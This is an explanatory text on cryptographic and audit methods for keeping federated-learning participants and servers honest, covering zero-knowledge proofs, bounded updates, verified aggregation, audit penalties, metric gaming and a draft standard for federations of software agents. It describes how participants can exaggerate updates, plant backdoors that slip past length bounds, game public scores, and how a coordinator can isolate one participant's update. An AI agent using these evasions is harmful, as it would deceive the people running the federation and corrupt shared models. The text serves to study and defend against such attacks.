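None of these techniques proves that an agent's declared loss is its true loss. Suppose C's true loss is (x−2)² + 2, but C declares 3(x−2)² + 2 before training starts. C can then prove that it computed the gradient 6(x−2) correctly from the declared loss, but the model still moves too far in C's favour.

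### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. An agent commits to a number v by publishing

g^v · h^r

where r is a random number that it keeps secret. The public values g and h belong to a mathematical group in which nobody knows a practical way to recover exponents. The random r hides v, and the agent cannot later open the same commitment to a different number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so a server can add values that it cannot read.

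A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a secret has some property and reveals nothing else about it. In a simple case, an agent has published R = g^r and wants to show that it knows r:

1. The agent picks a random k and sends K = g^k.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
3. The agent sends s = k + c · r.
4. The verifier checks that g^s = K · R^c.

An impostor can prepare for one challenge, but anyone able to answer two different challenges for the same K could calculate r from the answers. The verifier learns nothing about r because k masks it. In practice, the agent derives c from a hash of the other values, so it can produce the proof without exchanging messages with the verifier, and anyone can check the proof later.

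*Range proofs* use the same tools. To show that a hidden number lies between 0 and 15, an agent can commit to the number's four binary digits, prove that each is 0 or 1, and prove that the digits, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1 respectively, add up to the number.

### A bound on hidden updates

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, combine range proofs with secure aggregation by a single server. Agents first convert their updates to whole numbers. A round then works as follows:

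1. The agents agree on secret masks r_i, as in ordinary secure aggregation. The server can recover only the total mask r, even if some agents drop out.
2. For each entry w of its update, an agent sends the pair g^w · h^(r_i) and g^(r_i).
3. The agent proves that both halves of the pair contain the same mask and that its update respects the bound. The bound can apply to each entry or to the length of the whole update.
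4. The server discards any update whose proof fails and flags the agent.
5. The server multiplies the second halves together and compares the product with g^r. If they differ, an agent has used a wrong mask, and the server abandons the round.
6. The server multiplies the first halves together, removes h^r and searches for the remaining exponent, which is the sum of the updates.

At x = 0, the four agents' first halves multiply to g^(−15) · h^r. Recovering an exponent is infeasible in general, but the exponent of g comes from a small range, so a search finds it quickly.

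Step 5 detects cheating but doesn't identify the cheater, so one agent could keep spoiling rounds. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes an additional proof that the masks shared by each pair of agents match, which identifies the agent at fault.

RoFL keeps updates private even if the server violates the protocol and colludes with some of the agents. It guarantees a correct sum only if the server follows the protocol, so it supports the first claim in the table but not the second.

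Another design, used in *PINE* (2023), splits each update among several servers, which together check its length without seeing the update itself. Lycklama and colleagues accept that using several servers is more efficient, but say the required trust is hard to achieve in practice. That trust may be easier to achieve among a few rival companies, since each could run one of the servers.

### What the bound leaves possible

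Suppose the four agents must prove that no gradient is longer than 4.5, and honest agents clip theirs to that length. This is the smallest limit that leaves the honest result at 1.25. The table shows where training ends if some agents multiply their gradients by ten, both without the limit and with the multiplied gradients clipped to 4.5.

| Who exaggerates | Without a bound | With a bound of 4.5 |
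|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.86 | 1.25 |
| A and C | 1.46 | 0.75 |
| All four | 1.25 | About 0.75 |

The bound stops C from gaining by exaggerating, because C's honest gradient already reaches it. A's does not, so A can exaggerate and cut its loss from 1.56 to 0.56. Every update in the last column would pass the range proof. If all four agents send the largest updates the bound allows, only the direction of each update matters, and the result is close to the median of their optima.

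Bounds work well against crude attacks. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, one of the 30 agents in a round could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden error on chosen inputs, in an image classifier by scaling up its update. A bound on update length prevented this.

The bound did not stop a patient attacker who picked rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, and trained the model to read them as ones. The attacker only had to mislabel these inputs and otherwise train as usual. When one such attacker took part in every round, the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds. Lycklama and colleagues argue that no bound can prevent this without also stopping the model from learning honest but unusual records, which are the main contribution of an agent with unusual needs.

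### Checking the server's work

Lesaignoux and colleagues address the opposite problem, a server that may cheat. Each agent publishes commitments to its update, scaled to length one, and to its original length. The server sees the actual numbers and does the following:

1. It adds up the scaled updates and measures the angle between each update and the total.
2. It excludes updates whose cosine similarity to the total is below a public threshold, and averages the rest at their original lengths.
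3. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it calculated the similarities, exclusions and average correctly.

Anyone can check the proofs against the published commitments, so the server cannot leave out or replace an update unnoticed. This requires a public record that nobody can alter and a way to stop agents from submitting twice. If agents might collude with the server, they also have to prove that they scaled their updates properly.

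The rule is simple so that it is easier to prove. It still performed well in tests with three classification tasks and six attacks, losing an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. The median lost 2.8, and the team's earlier method, which is impractical to verify, lost 1.8.

The prototype produced and checked its proofs within minutes on a virtual machine with an Intel Core Ultra 7 165H processor and 32 GB of memory. The proofs took up hundreds of megabytes, and every training round needs new ones. The main resource requirements grow with the number of parameters times the number of agents. The prototype's settings meet the paper's condition for avoiding numerical overflow only while that product stays below about 740,000, so twenty agents could train a model with at most about 37,000 parameters. Larger models need a larger cryptographic group or less numerical precision.

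When agents have different goals, a correct proof may confirm a result that some of them don't want. At x = 1.25, the scaled gradients of A, B, C and D are 1, 1, −1 and 1, so any positive threshold excludes C. The proofs hide which agents the server excluded, and how many, to give attackers less feedback. C can therefore verify that the server followed the rule without learning that its update was excluded.

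### Proving noise and training

An agent that promises to add noise could choose a convenient value, such as zero. To prevent this, the agent and the server can generate the noise together from coin flips:

1. The agent commits to a list of secret bits and proves that each is 0 or 1.
2. The server publishes a random list of the same length.
3. Wherever the server's bit is 1, both sides flip the agent's bit. The server can do this on the commitments without seeing the bits.
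4. The agent adds the number of ones, minus half the length of the list, to its update and proves that it did so.

The agent chose its bits before seeing the server's, and the server never sees the agent's, so neither can control or predict the noise. The sum of n fair coin flips has a standard deviation of √n/2. Noise with a standard deviation of ten units therefore takes 400 flips per parameter, or 40 million for a model with 100,000 parameters. Generating the noise this way also closes the gap that secure aggregation leaves when agents omit noise that others rely on.

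In a *proof of training*, the agent commits to its dataset before the first round, then proves in each round that its update follows from the current model, the committed records and the agreed training steps. Public randomness should determine which records the agent uses, because otherwise it could pick the ones that favour its goal.

Training is difficult to prove because it involves so much computation. In a simple network, each training step takes about three multiplications per parameter for each record. Ten steps on batches of 32 records with 100,000 parameters therefore take about 96 million multiplications, whereas a range proof covers only the 100,000 entries of the finished update.

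An auditor can instead repeat a random sample of the training steps. If an agent falsifies 5 of 100 steps and the auditor repeats 20, the chance of catching at least one is 68%. But an agent can gain influence without falsifying any step, by training honestly and then scaling up the update it sends. The auditor should therefore always check how the agent computed its update from its trained model.

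### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, which encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the program with a key from the manufacturer. An agent checks this signature, a step called *remote attestation*, and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. It then encrypts its update so that only this program can decrypt it.

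A program running inside a secure chip can see every update, compute a median and add noise, while the operator sees only the result. This largely resolves the conflict between privacy and robust aggregation, and it removes the need to prove each calculation. The agents have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the code, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips. Running the training itself inside these chips is riskier because each agent has physical access to its own machine. The hardware also cannot detect false records in the data it receives.

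### When an audit deters

Auditing can take less work than proving every calculation correct. Agents commit to their data and updates in every round, and an auditor later asks some of them to open their commitments, then repeats their calculations. The audited agents give up some privacy, but only to the auditor.

Let p be the probability that an audit catches a dishonest agent and q the probability that it wrongly flags an honest one. A penalty P deters an agent that could gain G by lying if

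(p − q) · P > G

Agent A gains 0.68 by tripling its gradient. If the auditor checks A with a probability of 10% and never makes a mistake, the penalty has to exceed 6.8, in units of A's loss, to deter A from cheating. If the probability q of penalizing an honest A is 4%, the penalty has to exceed 11.4, and an honest A would face an expected penalty of 0.46, two thirds of what it could gain by cheating.

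An audit that checks only for long updates would flag C equally often whether or not C is honest, so p equals q and no penalty deters C. The auditor has to compare updates with committed data and a declared loss.

Repeated audits help deter cheating. If each of 100 rounds has a 1% chance of an audit, an agent that cheats throughout has a 63% chance of being audited at least once. A penalty above 1.08 would then deter A, provided that A cannot avoid it by leaving. A deposit would help prevent that, as with other payments.

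Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, derive the same kind of threshold. They also consider a second threshold, above which penalties discourage useful cooperation because audits sometimes flag it too. They claim the first threshold never exceeds the second, which would mean a suitable penalty always exists.

Their proof does not establish this, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose harmful cheating gains an agent 10, useful cooperation gains each partner 1, and audits flag both 10% of the time. Deterring the cheating requires a penalty of at least 100, but any penalty above 10 also deters the cooperation. No penalty can deter one without the other, so the operator needs an audit that better distinguishes them.

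### Choosing whom to audit

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to choose which agents to audit when the number of audits is limited. The auditor selects agents one at a time, each time adding the one that most increases the expected reduction in harm. If extra audits never do harm and have diminishing returns, this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected reduction for the same number of audits.

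Diminishing returns are a strong assumption when agents collude. Suppose the auditor can expose two colluding agents only by comparing their records. Auditing both is worth 10, auditing either alone is worth nothing, and auditing an unrelated third agent is worth 1. If the auditor can audit only two agents, the method picks the third agent first, so its two audits are worth 1 instead of 10.

The auditor also has to estimate f, which requires knowing roughly who is likely to cheat. Some audits should be random, because if agents can predict who will be audited, the rest can cheat without risking an audit.

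### Measuring metric gaming

Some operators reward agents according to a public score, which agents may learn to raise without improving the model. Kim and colleagues call the true aim *welfare*, and measure the room for such gaming with a *manipulability index*. It is the largest value, over all agents and the changes of behaviour open to them, of

[ΔM]₊ / ([ΔW]₊ + ε)

ΔM and ΔW are the resulting changes in the score and in welfare. The plus sign replaces negative changes with zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

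The index is hard to interpret. Whenever a change harms welfare, the denominator is ε, so a slightly harmful change counts as much as a disastrous one, and halving ε doubles the result. The index is zero only if no agent can raise the score at all, even by improving the model, whereas Kim and colleagues treat zero as a sign that nobody can game the score.

Their *price of gaming* is the share of welfare lost when agents game the score:

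(W_honest − W_gaming) / W_honest

In one experiment, 30 agents trained a classifier on the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST. The public score was accuracy on the first five classes, and welfare was accuracy on the last five. Nine agents ignored the last five classes and overfitted to the public test images.

| Accuracy | All honest | Nine gaming |
|---|---|---|
| First five classes, public images | 86.8% | 97.2% |
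| All classes, hidden images | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Last five classes, hidden images | 89.8% | 86.2% |

The price of gaming was 4%, but errors on the last five classes rose by about a third. An operator who looked only at the first two rows would have seen an improvement.

But the experiment defines the last five classes as the true aim. If some agents need only the first five, the same training serves their goals, and overall accuracy also rises. Agents with different goals have to agree on a measure of welfare before they can decide which behaviour counts as gaming.

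In another test, on handwritten characters, an attack instead raised welfare from 0.38 to 0.50 because the defence had performed badly without the attack. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of a poor baseline, not as evidence that attacks help.

Another experiment tested how well an auditor can estimate the federation's accuracy loss from a random sample of agents. With a tenth of the agents, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, more than half of the 4% loss in the main experiment. With half of the agents, the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points. Such an audit can estimate the loss but not identify who caused it. The experiment did not test the method for choosing whom to audit.

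In a separate simulation, raising penalties fivefold reduced the price only from 67% to 64%. Giving the public score less weight brought that score closer to true welfare but slightly increased the price.

### What a draft for agent systems requires

Kale's July 2026 Internet-Draft covers federations in which software agents from different organisations learn things from their work, such as which tools completed a task. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. This one is a single author's informational proposal, not a standard, and expires in January 2027.

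Participants must be able to inspect the training configuration, including the clipping rule, the privacy budget and the minimum number of participants per round. They must refuse to take part if a required field is missing or the configuration conflicts with their own policy. They must tie every update to one task, round and model version, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere.

Most of the verification is optional, including trusted hardware and the signed records that would let participants check which updates the server accepted and what total it used. Each update should carry a signature and statements that the participant clipped it and followed the privacy rules, but the statements don't prove that the participant did either. Kale lists verified clipping as an open question.

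The draft also describes an attack that works even when the sum is correct. A dishonest coordinator fills a round with one target and participants it controls, then subtracts the controlled participants' updates from the total to recover the target's. Kale recommends choosing participants with a random seed that the coordinator committed to in advance, and having each participant add noise.

In the draft's worked example, 25 of 250 organisations take part in each of 100 rounds, and cutting the noise from 2 to 1.1 times the clipping limit raises ε from about 2.9 to 7.5.

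The required configuration fields do not include the loss function, so a participant could train towards its own goal, report its clipping and noise truthfully, and still meet every requirement for its updates.
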